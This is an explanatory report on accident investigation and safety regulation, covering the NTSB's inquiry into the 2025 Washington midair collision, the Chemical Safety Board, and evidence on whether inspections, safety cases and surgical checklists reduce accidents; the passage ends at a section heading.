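Companies may be reluctant to buy emergency equipment, such as a spare well cap or a portable pump, because it earns nothing and may never be used. Buying it can also look like an admission that prevention may fail, which is awkward for a company that has told its neighbours the plant is safe. Having an emergency plan also carries a risk, because managers who trust it may tolerate a higher chance of an accident.

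In Japan, reluctance to admit that an accident could happen weakened preparations for one. In 2006, the country's nuclear safety agency resisted a proposal to strengthen evacuation planning, partly because it might alarm the public. The plans in force in 2011 covered at most 10 kilometres around a plant, but the government had to evacuate people up to 20 kilometres from the Fukushima plant. TEPCO acknowledged in 2012 that it had feared stronger measures against severe accidents would increase public anxiety and encourage lawsuits.

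## How are accidents investigated, and how do the lessons take effect?

Accident investigations are meant to prevent future accidents, and aviation has the most developed system for them. The international rules are in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation that nearly every country has joined. In the United States, the investigator is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency with a five-member board and about 400 staff.

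On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet flying for American Airlines collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people aboard died. The National Transportation Safety Board took a year to investigate.

### From the wreckage to a cause

Under Annex 13, the country where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation. It must promptly notify the country that registered the aircraft and the countries whose companies designed, built and operated it. Each may send a representative with technical advisers. Although the flight was domestic, Canada took part in the Washington investigation because a Canadian company had designed and built the jet.

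American aircraft operators must notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) of an accident immediately. Until investigators take charge, the operator must preserve the wreckage, the flight recorders and relevant documents. Nobody may disturb the wreckage except to reach survivors, protect the public or prevent further damage. The NTSB then sends an investigator-in-charge and a team of specialists in subjects such as engines, air traffic control and human performance.

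The recorders showed why the helicopter crew may have misunderstood the controller. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026), the NTSB chairwoman's testimony to the Senate, compares what the controller said with what the helicopter's recorder picked up. About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the crew that a jet was "circling" to another runway. Radio reception was poor, and the word "circling" is missing from the helicopter's recording. Less than 20 seconds before the collision, the controller told the crew to pass behind the jet, but someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone switch for 0.8 seconds and blocked the words "pass behind that".

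Investigators also rule explanations out. The NTSB ruled out a shortage of controllers. The tower was below its target staffing level, and one controller was handling both helicopters and airliners, 12 aircraft in all, but the NTSB found that enough people were on duty to split the work and that the supervisor had chosen not to. It also ruled out fatigue, mechanical failure and bad weather.

The helicopter crew had twice said they could see the jet and had asked to keep clear of it by sight. According to Homendy, the controller probably expected them to keep clear, which made it harder to notice that they weren't doing so. The controller's monitoring was supposed to be a second barrier, but it depended partly on the crew's own lookout, which was the first.

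Helicopters on the route had to stay below 200 feet. At the river's eastern bank, a helicopter at that height would pass only about 75 feet below a jet on a normal approach to the runway. The collision happened at 278 feet. When investigators tested other Black Hawks from the same unit, the altimeters differed from the true height by 80 to 130 feet, so a crew could lose all of that separation while believing they were within the limit.

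Data about the danger already existed. Between October 2021 and December 2024, the NTSB counted more than 15,000 occasions when a helicopter and a commercial aircraft near the airport were less than a nautical mile apart horizontally and less than 400 feet apart vertically. Flying's *NTSB Urges ‘Immediate Action’ at D.C. Airport Following Fatal Midair* calls these near misses, but such distances can be routine at a busy airport. In 85 cases, the aircraft were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. An FAA analyst could have found these cases before the accident.

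After the staff draft a report, the board members debate it in public. Homendy (2026) told the meeting of 27 January that members and staff were discussing the draft together for the first time, as federal open-government law requires. The board then votes on the findings, the recommendations and the "probable cause", which can include several causes.

The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* begins its statement of probable cause with the FAA's decision to put a helicopter route so close to a runway approach, and its failure to review the route and the data or act on earlier warnings. The statement later lists the helicopter crew's failure to stay clear of the jet, the workload in the tower, and the Army's failure to make pilots aware of altimeter errors.

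### Should the manufacturer help investigate?

The NTSB cannot employ an expert on every aircraft, so it invites organisations involved in an accident, which it calls parties, to lend their own. The FAA takes part by law, and others join only if they can supply useful technical knowledge. In the Washington case, the parties included the FAA, the Army, the airline, and the pilots' and controllers' unions. Their specialists work in groups led by NTSB staff and help to collect and check facts.

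The party system can create a conflict of interest, because a party may have a great deal to lose from the findings. A manufacturer's engineers who explain how a part works and help design the tests can steer the investigation away from a fault without lying. RAND researchers who reviewed the system at the NTSB's request warned about this in 1999 and urged the agency to use more independent experts.

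After a Boeing 737 crashed near Pittsburgh in 1994 and killed 132 people, Boeing was a party to the investigation and argued that the evidence pointed to a pilot's mistaken use of the rudder. In 1999, the NTSB instead concluded that a valve had probably jammed and moved the rudder opposite to the pilot's command. But the investigation took more than four years and relied heavily on Boeing's knowledge of its own design.

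As a safeguard, the NTSB bars parties from sending lawyers, insurers or anyone who represents claimants. Including rival parties also helps, because a pilots' union, for example, has good reason to challenge a manufacturer that blames the pilots. The parties can submit their own conclusions, which the NTSB publishes, but only NTSB staff write the analysis. The agency can also punish a party that breaks the rules. In 2024, it found that Boeing had given reporters unreleased information about the panel that blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX. Boeing remained a party, but it lost access to the NTSB's investigative information and the right to question witnesses at the hearing.

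These safeguards work best when the parties disagree. If the manufacturer, the airline and the regulator all prefer the same explanation, the NTSB needs enough expertise of its own to question it.

### Independence, blame and evidence

The NTSB began in 1967 as part of the Department of Transportation, which also contains the FAA. Congress separated it from the department in 1974, according to the NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). A regulator that investigates an accident may have to decide whether its own rules or inspectors contributed. In the Washington case, for example, an FAA investigation would have had to list the FAA's own decisions first among the causes. Annex 13 now requires every country's investigating authority to be independent of its aviation regulator.

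The NTSB is independent of the regulator, but politicians still have influence over it. The president nominates its members, and Congress sets its budget. In May 2025, President Trump dismissed the board's vice chairman, Alvin Brown, before his term ended.

Annex 13 also says that the only purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame or liability. This approach, called no-blame investigation, encourages people to speak openly. A mechanic who expects an honest answer to be used in a lawsuit will say as little as possible, and investigators may never learn that the maintenance instructions were confusing.

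American law bars lawyers from using any part of a National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report, including the probable cause, in a suit for damages. NTSB employees can testify about facts they observed, but not about their opinion of the cause. The agency may publish a transcript of a cockpit recording, but not the audio.

These limits don't give anyone immunity. Lawyers can use the factual evidence the NTSB publishes and question witnesses themselves. In December 2025, a month before the board voted on its findings, the US government admitted liability for the Washington collision in a lawsuit brought by a victim's family. If an accident looks like a deliberate crime, the FBI takes over. In France, by contrast, prosecutors usually open a criminal inquiry alongside the safety investigation after a fatal crash.

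The NTSB can't get all the evidence through goodwill, so it also has legal powers to enter an accident site, examine and test wreckage, and subpoena documents and testimony. Federal courts enforce these subpoenas. But they can't help when a record was never made, and Boeing, for example, had no record of who had refitted the Alaska Airlines panel without its bolts.

### Recommendations without force

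The NTSB has issued more than 15,000 recommendations since 1967, but it cannot write rules, ground aircraft or fine anyone. The transportation secretary has 90 days to answer each recommendation addressed to the department and must explain any refusal. The NTSB then judges whether the response is acceptable, keeps the recommendation open if action is still due, and publishes its status.

Some recommendations take effect quickly. On 11 March 2025, six weeks after the Washington collision, the NTSB urged the FAA to close part of the helicopter route whenever aircraft were using the runway involved. The transportation secretary acted on the recommendation immediately. The measure was inexpensive and affected only a few operators at one airport.

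The final report contained 74 findings and 50 new recommendations, of which 33 went to the FAA and 8 to the Army. The most disputed recommendation was an old one, to require ADS-B In, which receives the positions that other aircraft broadcast and shows pilots the traffic around them. It can also show many aircraft that aren't broadcasting, because ground stations relay their radar positions. Most aircraft near busy airports must have ADS-B Out, which broadcasts their position, but they don't need ADS-B In. The NTSB had called for ADS-B In several times over two decades without persuading the FAA to require it, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Chair Testifies Before Senate Commerce Committee on DCA Crash Investigation*.

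The jet's older warning system alerted its pilots about 20 seconds before the collision. A simulation described by the NTSB (2026) found that ADS-B In would have alerted them to the helicopter's direction and distance 59 seconds before the collision and again at 35 seconds. Homendy has said the collision would not have happened with this equipment. The simulation supports a slightly weaker claim, because it shows when the pilots would have heard the alerts but not how they would have responded.

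Congress can make a recommendation binding, but both chambers have to agree on a text first. In December 2025, the Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, which would require ADS-B In. Some House members objected to the cost for owners of small aircraft and drafted a rival bill, the ALERT Act. On 26 February 2026, the NTSB's members told House leaders that they could not support the rival bill because it fell short of many of their recommendations, including the one on ADS-B In. A senior NTSB official accused its drafters of trying to "water-down" the agency's proposals.

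The House committees then rewrote the bill with the NTSB's help. In March, the NTSB accepted that the new version would address its recommendations (*Statement from the National Transportation Safety Board*, 2026), and the House passed it in April. But the House and Senate bills still differed, and the two chambers spent months negotiating, mainly over military aircraft.

On 7 December 2026, congressional leaders announced a final deal, which they planned to include in a larger year-end package. Congress had not yet voted on it. *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements* (Walsh, 2026) reports that aircraft that must carry ADS-B Out would also have to carry and use ADS-B In by the end of 2031, almost seven years after the collision. The deal would also bar the military from switching off its broadcasts on routine or proficiency flights. The Black Hawk was not broadcasting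 on the night of the collision, although it was on a training flight, according to ABC News' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms to prevent another* (2026).

The NTSB can identify a danger but has no power to remove it. If it wrote the rules, it would sometimes have to investigate its own rules, a conflict Congress removed in 1974. Investigators can also mostly leave aside the costs that a regulator must weigh. When asked at the Senate hearing about the cost of ADS-B In, Homendy called human life "priceless".

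The recommendation looks reasonable in this case even when preventing deaths is given a dollar value. The Department of Transportation values preventing a death at about $14 million, so preventing a collision that kills 67 people is worth about $940 million. Fitting ADS-B In to an Airbus A321 costs around $50,000, according to figures from the hearing. At that price, $940 million would equip almost 19,000 airliners, more than twice as many as U.S. airlines have. The real cost is less certain, because some older cockpits may be harder to modify. Private pilots can buy a portable receiver for as little as $400, but the pilots' union argues that portable devices are no substitute for displays and alerts built into the cockpit.

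### Reports of accidents that didn't happen

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles Airport near Washington, hit a mountain and killed all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no one passed the warning on to TWA's pilots.

The FAA responded by inviting pilots and controllers to report near misses, but many were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. So since 1976, the space agency NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System with FAA funding. NASA doesn't make aviation rules and has no power to punish pilots.

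Suppose a pilot misreads an instruction and climbs 500 feet too high, into the path of another aircraft. The pilot sends NASA a report. Analysts read it and may phone the pilot for more information. They remove names and other identifying details, and send the pilot a dated receipt. If the danger is urgent, NASA alerts the FAA or the manufacturer. The anonymous account goes into a public database. Pilots, controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and others send about 100,000 reports a year.

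The pilot gets two kinds of protection. The FAA may not use the report as evidence against the pilot. And if the FAA learns of the mistake some other way, such as from radar, it can still record a violation but won't impose a fine or suspension, provided that:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the pilot is unqualified;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the past five years;
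- the pilot sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of becoming aware of it.

Reporting an accident or a crime brings no protection. NASA passes accident reports to the NTSB and the FAA, and reports of crimes to the Department of Justice and the FAA, without removing the names.

The database is useful for discovering problems but poor for measuring them. If reports about one airport double, the danger may have grown, or one airline may have encouraged its pilots to report. Warnings also help only if somebody acts on them, and psychologists have found that people often treat a near miss as evidence that the system works. The FAA had years of radar data on close encounters near Washington but did not move the helicopter route.

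### The Chemical Safety Board

Congress tried to copy the NTSB for the chemical industry by authorising the Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) in 1990. The CSB began work in 1998. Like the NTSB, it is separate from the regulators and can enter sites and issue subpoenas, and nobody may use its findings in a suit for damages. Companies must report a chemical release to the CSB within eight hours if it causes a death, a serious injury or substantial damage to property.

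| | NTSB | CSB |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accidents it covers | All civil aviation accidents, and major ones in other transport | Serious chemical releases at fixed sites |
| Annual budget | $145 million | $14 million |
| Staff | 416 in September 2025 | Just over 40 |
| Can make binding rules | No | No |
| Who must answer its recommendations | The transportation secretary, within 90 days | The Environmental Protection Agency and the labor secretary, within 180 days |

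With so few staff, the CSB can fully investigate only a small share of serious accidents. Companies tend to adopt its advice, TribLive reports, but the CSB has had less success with some regulators. In 2006, it recommended a federal standard for combustible dust, which can explode when a cloud of it meets a spark. OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, began work on a standard in 2009, after a sugar refinery explosion killed 14 people, but abandoned it in 2017.

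The Trump administration wants to abolish the CSB. It argues that the agency duplicates work by OSHA and the Environmental Protection Agency, according to Chemistry World's *Congress rescues industry watchdog earmarked for closure by Trump administration*. Both agencies investigate chemical accidents, but mainly to check whether a company broke their rules. They are less likely than the CSB to conclude that the rules or their own inspections were inadequate. After an explosion at a BP refinery in Texas killed 15 people in 2005, the CSB found that OSHA had carried out too few thorough inspections of refineries. OSHA then started a national inspection programme.

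By January 2026, the White House had tried to close the CSB in five budget requests, and Congress had funded it each time, according to Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding*. That month, Congress approved $14 million for the 2026 financial year. The CSB's *Budget Request FY 2027* states that the president again proposes $0. In June, a House committee approved a bill that would keep the agency's funding unchanged, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Interior, Environment, and Related Agencies* (2026).

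The CSB kept working in the meantime, and began an investigation after a chemical tank failed at a packaging plant in Longview, Washington, on 26 May 2026. The local member of Congress, Marie Gluesenkamp Perez, asked the administration to fund the agency instead of closing it (OPB, 2026).

Congress can protect the CSB's budget, but only the president can nominate its members. The five-seat board has had only two members since July 2025, and both terms end in February 2027, according to Safety+Health's *Inspector general says vacant seats may hinder Chemical Safety Board’s effectiveness*. Unless the Senate confirms new members by then, the agency could have money and investigators but no board to approve their reports.

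## Do these regimes reduce accidents?

Certificates, inspections, safety cases and investigations cost money, and are worth it only if they make accidents rarer or less harmful. There is good evidence that workplace inspections modestly reduce ordinary injuries. For disasters, researchers have to rely on trends in leaks and near misses, on comparisons between companies or countries, and on the opinions of people who know the industry.

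### The trouble with counting disasters

No accident on a British offshore installation since 1988 has come close to Piper Alpha's 167 deaths. That looks like a success for the safety case rules that followed, but luck could also explain it. Suppose disasters of that size had been happening once every 25 years on average. If nothing had changed, the chance of going 38 years without another would be

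e^(−38/25) ≈ 0.22

or more than 1 in 5. By the 3/*n* rule for failure-free tests, it would take 75 years without a disaster to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen below one in 25 years.

Before-and-after comparisons are also misleading because governments tend to rewrite the rules just after a disaster, when the record looks its worst. Imagine 100 identical plants that each have a 1 in 50 chance of a serious accident in any year. In a typical year, two plants have an accident. If inspectors visit those two and do nothing useful, there is a 96% chance that neither has an accident the following year, and the visits will seem to have worked. The economist David Levine (2012) told Congress that inspectors often visit a workplace because injuries have jumped, and that injuries usually fall soon after a jump anyway.

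Changes in accident rates after a new rule are hard to attribute to the rule, because technology improves over the same years and the rule can change what companies record. In the late 1980s, the US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, imposed multimillion-dollar fines on a few large factories for poor record-keeping. The injury rates reported by very large factories then more than doubled, according to Levine, though the work had not become twice as dangerous.

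### Inspections chosen by lottery

Choosing workplaces for inspection at random avoids most of these problems, because those chosen and those not chosen should be alike on average. From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these with 409 others from the same industries and regions. The study counted workers' compensation claims instead of using the injury logs that inspectors check, because an inspection gives an employer no new reason to report more claims.

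Inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs than expected from the comparison group. The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied. They found no sign that inspections harmed the businesses, but the estimate for sales was imprecise, consistent with anything from an 8.4% fall to an 8.8% rise.

Levine described the study to Congress as a randomised controlled trial, but a review by the US Department of Labor disagreed. The researchers did not have the list from which the agency drew workplaces, so they had to find similar firms for comparison, and inspectors had some discretion over which of the chosen workplaces to visit. The review rated the evidence of cause and effect as "moderate". It also noted that injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections, which makes a hidden difference between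 them less likely.

The same three researchers then studied a federal programme that did have a complete lottery. It covered 13,251 workplaces with high injury rates between 2001 and 2010, most of them in manufacturing, transport, warehousing and nursing homes. According to Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation that supported the study, workplaces that OSHA chose for inspection had 3% fewer injuries causing time off work over the year they were chosen and the next three. If inspections had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 7% of the time, which is above the 5% limit researchers usually use.

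The 3% understates the effect of an inspection because inspectors never reached about 20% of the chosen workplaces and visited 24% of those not chosen within three years. Dividing 3% by the 56-point gap in inspection rates gives roughly 5% per inspection. The published paper, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), puts the effect at 9%, or 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years. It covers a longer period than the first analysis and probably corrects for the late inspections in its own way.

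An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400. If it prevents 2.4 serious injuries, the agency spends about $1,400 per injury prevented. If it prevents 0.8, the most cautious estimate, the agency spends about $4,300. Neither figure includes what employers spend on improvements. Johnson and colleagues also calculated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by sending inspectors where a statistical model predicted they would prevent the most. Choosing the workplaces with the most predicted injuries would have worked nearly as well.

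Earlier studies, which did not use lotteries, gave mixed results. Levine lists three, two from 1979 and one from 1991, that found no relation between OSHA inspections and injury rates. The newer studies are better designed, and together they are strong evidence that inspections prevent some injuries, although the size of the effect is uncertain.

Injury rates are much weaker evidence about explosions than about everyday accidents. The National Academies warn that offshore companies can reduce everyday injuries with little visible effect on the conditions that lead to a catastrophe. IMCA (2026), a trade association for marine contractors, reported that its members' injury rates fell in 2025 while deaths rose from three to seven. The rise in deaths may be chance, since ten deaths would split at least that unevenly between two years of equal risk about a third of the time.

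### Rules that require a plan

In the 1990s, 14 American states adopted management-based rules for toxic chemicals. Each plant had to review its own processes and write goals and procedures for reducing risk, but the states did not tell it which changes to make. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) used data on about 31,000 plants to compare those under the rules with those elsewhere. If toxic releases fell by 30% in states with the rules and by 20% in the others, for example, the comparison would attribute the extra 10 percentage points to the rules.

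Plants under the rules reduced their total pounds of chemical releases by more than other plants, and they were more likely to cut pollution at its source. This is reasonably good evidence that a duty to plan can change what factories do. But the states were not chosen at random, and those that adopted the rules may have differed in other ways that affected pollution. Total pounds also don't account for how toxic each chemical is, and the study covered chemical releases in general, not major accidents.

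The effect may not last. The National Academies cite this study and others and conclude that management-based rules seem to reduce risk in some settings, but that for some firms the planning eventually becomes paperwork. Managers fix the easy problems first, and it is then harder to keep them looking for others. Some companies also avoid the rules. A 1998 study of chemical risk plans found that some smaller firms stored chemicals off-site to stay below the legal threshold, in some cases under unsafe conditions. This increased the actual risk even though the plants appeared less hazardous on paper.

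For pipelines, the National Academies describe regulators' experience but give no measured effect on accidents. American pipeline operators must run "integrity management" programmes, in which they assess the risks to their own pipes and decide how to control them. The regulator expected expertise in risk modelling to spread quickly through the industry, but it spread slowly. The regulator added more detailed requirements because it was concerned about some operators' safety records. Many small gas utilities complained that they had too few engineers to design a programme, and the regulator helped develop software to guide them through it.

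### Reactors under new owners

Around 2001, about half of America's nuclear reactors passed from utilities with regulated prices to companies that sold electricity on the open market. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared the reactors that changed owners with those that didn't, before and after the sales, and found that safety improved at the reactors with new owners.

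Hausman looked at fires, serious enforcement actions, workers' radiation doses and unplanned power changes that indicate a malfunction. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare, but the result held up under several methods of analysis. The reactors also produced more electricity. Hausman argues that a reactor earns a large profit while it runs and nothing while it is shut, so an owner who keeps the profit has a stronger reason to avoid faults than a utility that can pass its costs on to customers.

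The NRC supervised both groups, so the comparison did not test regulation. But Hausman's explanation depends on a regulator that can close an unsafe plant, because that power helps make poor safety expensive. Hausman warned that the result might not hold if the rules became less strict, or at a plant near the end of its life, where an owner has little future profit to protect. The overhaul the NRC proposed in July 2026 may test the first warning. Hausman also assumed that fewer small faults mean a lower risk of a meltdown, but nobody could measure that risk directly.

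### Leaks in the North Sea

Oil and gas leaks have been a key measure of British offshore safety since Piper Alpha. A study led by Aberdeen University found that leaks fell by an average of 3.2% a year from 1995 to 2011, after allowing for the age and type of each installation. That adds up to a fall of about 40% over 16 years. The researchers credited the safety case rules, according to Energy Voice.

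The fall in leaks is well documented, but its cause is much less certain. The rules applied to every installation, so there was no unregulated group for comparison. There is also no good baseline from before the rules, because HSE's detailed leak records start in 1992, the year of the first safety case regulations. A gradual improvement in valves or gas detectors would have produced the same decline.

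The table shows what happened next. The figures up to 2021 come from HSE's *Offshore Statistics & Regulatory Activity Report 2021* (2022), and those for 2024 and 2025 come from OEUK (2026), the industry's trade body. The two sources classify some fuel spills differently.

| Year | All releases | Significant | Major |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2012 | 105 | 39 | 8 |
| 2015 | 93 | 33 | 3 |
| 2018 | 100 | 20 | 6 |
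| 2021 | 91 | 15 | 1 |
| 2024 | 92 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 67 | 19 | 0 |

Major releases have become much rarer. Energy Voice reports 192 between 1992 and 2012, an average of more than nine a year. From 2013 to 2021, the average was fewer than three a year.

Britain now produces less oil and gas, so the total number of releases should have fallen even if nothing has become safer. HSE therefore also calculates releases for every million barrels produced per day, and that rate was 67 in both 2012 and 2021. But the 2021 figure includes 22 spills of substances such as diesel and helicopter fuel, which HSE did not list separately in 2012. Without them, the 2021 rate would be about 51. Some of the 2012 releases may have been similar spills, so the rate probably fell by somewhere between zero and a quarter.

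In 2010, the industry also set itself a target of halving its leaks, and it cut them by 48% in three years, according to the trade magazine Offshore. Safety cases had been compulsory for about 15 years by then, so they can't fully explain such a sudden drop. The systems that companies had built for their safety cases may have helped them reduce leaks, but the leak figures aren't enough to confirm that.

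A low total can also hide serious leaks. In 2012/13, Britain had its fewest leaks on record but nine major ones, the most in 14 years, Energy Voice reported. The Elgin platform leaked for more than 50 days in 2012. In 2018, HSE warned operators that they had come "perilously close to disaster", according to the petroleum engineers' magazine JPT. OEUK's *Quarterly Offshore Hydrocarbon Release Report 2026* (2026) lists one major release in the first quarter of 2026, half a tonne of hydraulic oil on Piper B, the platform that replaced Piper Alpha.

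Four people died in accidents on British offshore installations between 2012 and 2021, not counting helicopter flights. HSE describes a fall, a collapse, an accident during lifeboat maintenance and a death by drowning or asphyxiation. None of the four died in a fire or explosion, the main dangers safety cases were meant to control. That is encouraging, but ten years is too short to show that the risk of another Piper Alpha has fallen.

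### Britain, Norway and the United States

If safety cases work, countries that use them or something similar should have fewer accidents than countries that rely on detailed rules. *Offshore Oil and Gas Drilling* (Bennear, 2015) compared Britain, Norway and the United States. All three were moving towards the same mixture of strict liability, detailed rules and management-based rules, and each had adopted its management-based rules after a serious accident in its own waters. Bennear had few data on the results, but concluded that they "call into question the superiority" of management-based rules over detailed ones.

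Even simple counts are hard to compare. Norway's regulator, Havtil, reported only five leaks in 2025, compared with 67 in Britain. But all five Norwegian leaks released at least 0.1 kilograms of oil or gas per second, while the British list for early 2026 includes a gas leak of less than one kilogram in total. Norway had no offshore deaths in 2025, and neither did Australia, according to its regulator, NOPSEMA (2026), but one year without deaths could easily be luck in a small industry.

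Havtil also counts near misses that could have become major accidents. There were 34 in 2025, and the number has been stable since 2013, though an index that gives more weight to the more dangerous ones has fallen over the long term. But Havtil also reported that the backlog of preventive maintenance on permanent installations nearly doubled in a year, and that more than 40% of workers surveyed thought poor maintenance had made their workplace less safe.

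These countries also differ in more than the type of rule they use. When the National Academies compared them in 2018, the United States had about 125 offshore inspectors for more than 2,000 facilities. Britain and Norway had fewer than 500 facilities between them, and relatively large staffs with the expertise to question a company's analysis. If the North Sea has a better record, the inspectors may explain more of the difference than the type of rule does.

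Companies also work in several countries. A drilling contractor that already has a safety management system for British waters may change little when the United States starts to require one. A comparison of its American accident record before and after the rule would then show little effect, even if such systems prevent accidents.

In *Incentives of the Offshore Oil and Gas Industry Regulatory Structure* (2023), the National Academies concluded that management-based rules have more advantages than disadvantages offshore, because hazards vary from one facility to another and the operator is in the best position to find them. This conclusion is expert judgement and does not rest on a measured fall in accidents.

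### Why flying became safer

Airlines have the most impressive long-term record. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated that the worldwide risk of a passenger being killed fell from about 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to about 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, a 39-fold improvement that is far too large to be due to chance.

It is much harder to say how much of this is due to regulation. Over the same period, engines became more reliable, flight simulators improved, and new instruments warned crews about high ground and other aircraft. Regulators made some of this equipment compulsory. After the 1974 crash near Dulles Airport, for example, the FAA required airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. The device's safety benefit depended on the engineers who invented it, the crash that showed why it was needed, and the rule that required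 it, so there is no sensible way to divide the credit.

Researchers have had more success with the narrower question of whether airlines learn from experience. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) used American data from 1990 to 2007 and compared each airline with its own record at other times, so that permanent differences between airlines wouldn't distort the result. Airlines became safer after accidents, including those at other airlines, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious. They did not improve after near misses with no clear sign of danger.

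The study shows a correlation, and other events could have affected an airline's safety at the same time. But the null result is consistent with the FAA's failure to act on the close encounters near Washington. It also suggests that someone has to identify which harmless-looking near misses could have killed people, and explain why to the people who can act.

### What experts conclude about safety cases and other rules

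There is very little direct evidence on whether safety cases themselves prevent accidents. The Aberdeen researchers complained of the same lack of evidence for the British rules, though the industry believes the rules work. The best evidence of how safety cases could prevent accidents is still HSE's 1995 evaluation, which shows that assessment can make a platform safer, but not how many accidents it has prevented.

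The UK government's 2019 review includes favourable views of safety cases from people who know the installations well, so these views deserve some weight. But they are opinions rather than measurements of whether safety cases reduce accidents, and the industry's main trade associations helped with the research.

The evidence on other types of rule is not much better. In the *Summary Assessment*, the closing chapter of its 2018 report, a National Academies committee found that claims about the strengths and weaknesses of each type are "too often anecdotal", and that there is a lack of systematic research into what works under which conditions. The committee therefore declined to name a best type. It advises choosing rules that fit the problem, the companies and the regulator's staff, and combining several types where that helps.

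Engineers understand how steel pipelines corrode, and a weak electric current protects almost all of them, so American and Canadian regulators require operators to use one. The danger from people digging near a pipeline depends much more on its location. American operators must all join a system that lets people call before they dig, but each also writes its own plan, which might include more patrols or stronger casing where a pipe runs past houses.

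Regulators need a way to tell, before the next disaster, whether a new rule is working. The National Academies suggest that regulators and companies work together to track near misses and other early signs of danger, but doubt that these measures reflect the risk of disaster closely enough to serve as legal limits.

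## What happens when a model is moved to another sector?

After a disaster, governments often copy a tool from an industry with a better safety record. These transfers are informal experiments, because the tool stays roughly the same while the hazards, workers and regulator change. The parts left out of the copy are often as important as those included.

### From the cockpit to the operating theatre

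Airline crews work through checklists so that nobody has to rely on memory. In 2008 the World Health Organization published a 19-item checklist for surgery. The team is supposed to go through it aloud at three points: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and at the end of the operation. Some items are technical, such as whether the patient has had antibiotics. Others, such as asking everyone in the room to introduce themselves, are meant to improve teamwork and make it easier for junior staff to speak up.

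*A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports a test of the checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. The death rate fell from 1.5% among 3,733 patients before the checklist to 0.8% among 3,955 patients afterwards, and complications fell from 11% to 7%. Britain's National Health Service began a nationwide programme within weeks.

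Ontario pushed its hospitals to adopt the checklist by making them publish how often they used it. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared outcomes in the three months before and the three months after adoption at 101 hospitals, covering more than 200,000 operations. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a drop small enough to be due to chance, and the complication rate hardly changed.

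The checklist may still have reduced deaths in Ontario. The data there are consistent with anything from a 20% cut in the odds of death to a 3% increase, and the small fall, if real, amounted to about 64 fewer deaths in the second period. But the data rule out anything like the near-halving in the eight hospitals. Ontario's many minor operations don't explain the gap. Among patients who stayed in hospital, 1.71% died before the checklist was introduced, slightly more than in the eight hospitals, and 1.58% died afterward.

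One explanation is that the first study overstated the benefit. It had no comparison group, and staff who know that researchers are watching may take more care. Another is that many Ontario teams ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations from mid-2010, but Lucian Leape of Harvard doubted such figures in an editorial reported in The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where teams fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations after it became compulsory. Deaths fell only among patients whose checklists were fully completed. That comparison probably overstates the checklist's benefit, because a team racing to save a dying patient is more likely to skip it.

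*A qualitative study comparing experiences of the surgical safety checklist in hospitals* (Aveling, McCulloch and Dixon-Woods, 2013) describes box-ticking that observers saw during 112 hours in operating theatres at two British hospitals and one in a low-income African country. The British teams used the checklist every time, but some staff carried on with other tasks during the checks, and one anaesthetist called the introductions ridiculous. At the African hospital, nurses often filled in the form alone. The hospital had no pens for marking the place to cut, yet staff always recorded that it had been marked. One nurse recorded a specimen as correctly labelled while it was still inside the patient. Staff worked shifts of up to 36 hours, and some feared that an honest record could be used against them.

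Hospitals in South Carolina received more help. They could join a 12-step programme in which they adapted the checklist, tried it on a small scale, and had coaches watch teams use it. According to Harvard's *South Carolina hospitals see major drop in post-surgical deaths*, the death rate after surgery fell from 3.38% in 2010 to 2.84% in 2013 at the 14 hospitals that finished the programme, while it rose from 3.5% to 3.71% at the other 44. But the 14 hospitals chose to take part, and hospitals willing to finish such a programme may have been improving anyway. In Ontario, 97 of the 101 hospitals also used an educational programme or something similar, but the province set no standard for it.

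*Safety of surgery* (González Mariño, 2024) assessed three studies that pooled earlier results. Each found death rates roughly a quarter lower with the checklist, but most of the underlying research was observational, and the review rated confidence in all three as "critically low". The checklist probably helps when a team really performs it. But airlines also train junior pilots to challenge captains and regularly test crews in simulators. Ontario copied the list and added a duty to report its use, which is much cheaper than copying the training.

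### A no-blame investigator for hospitals

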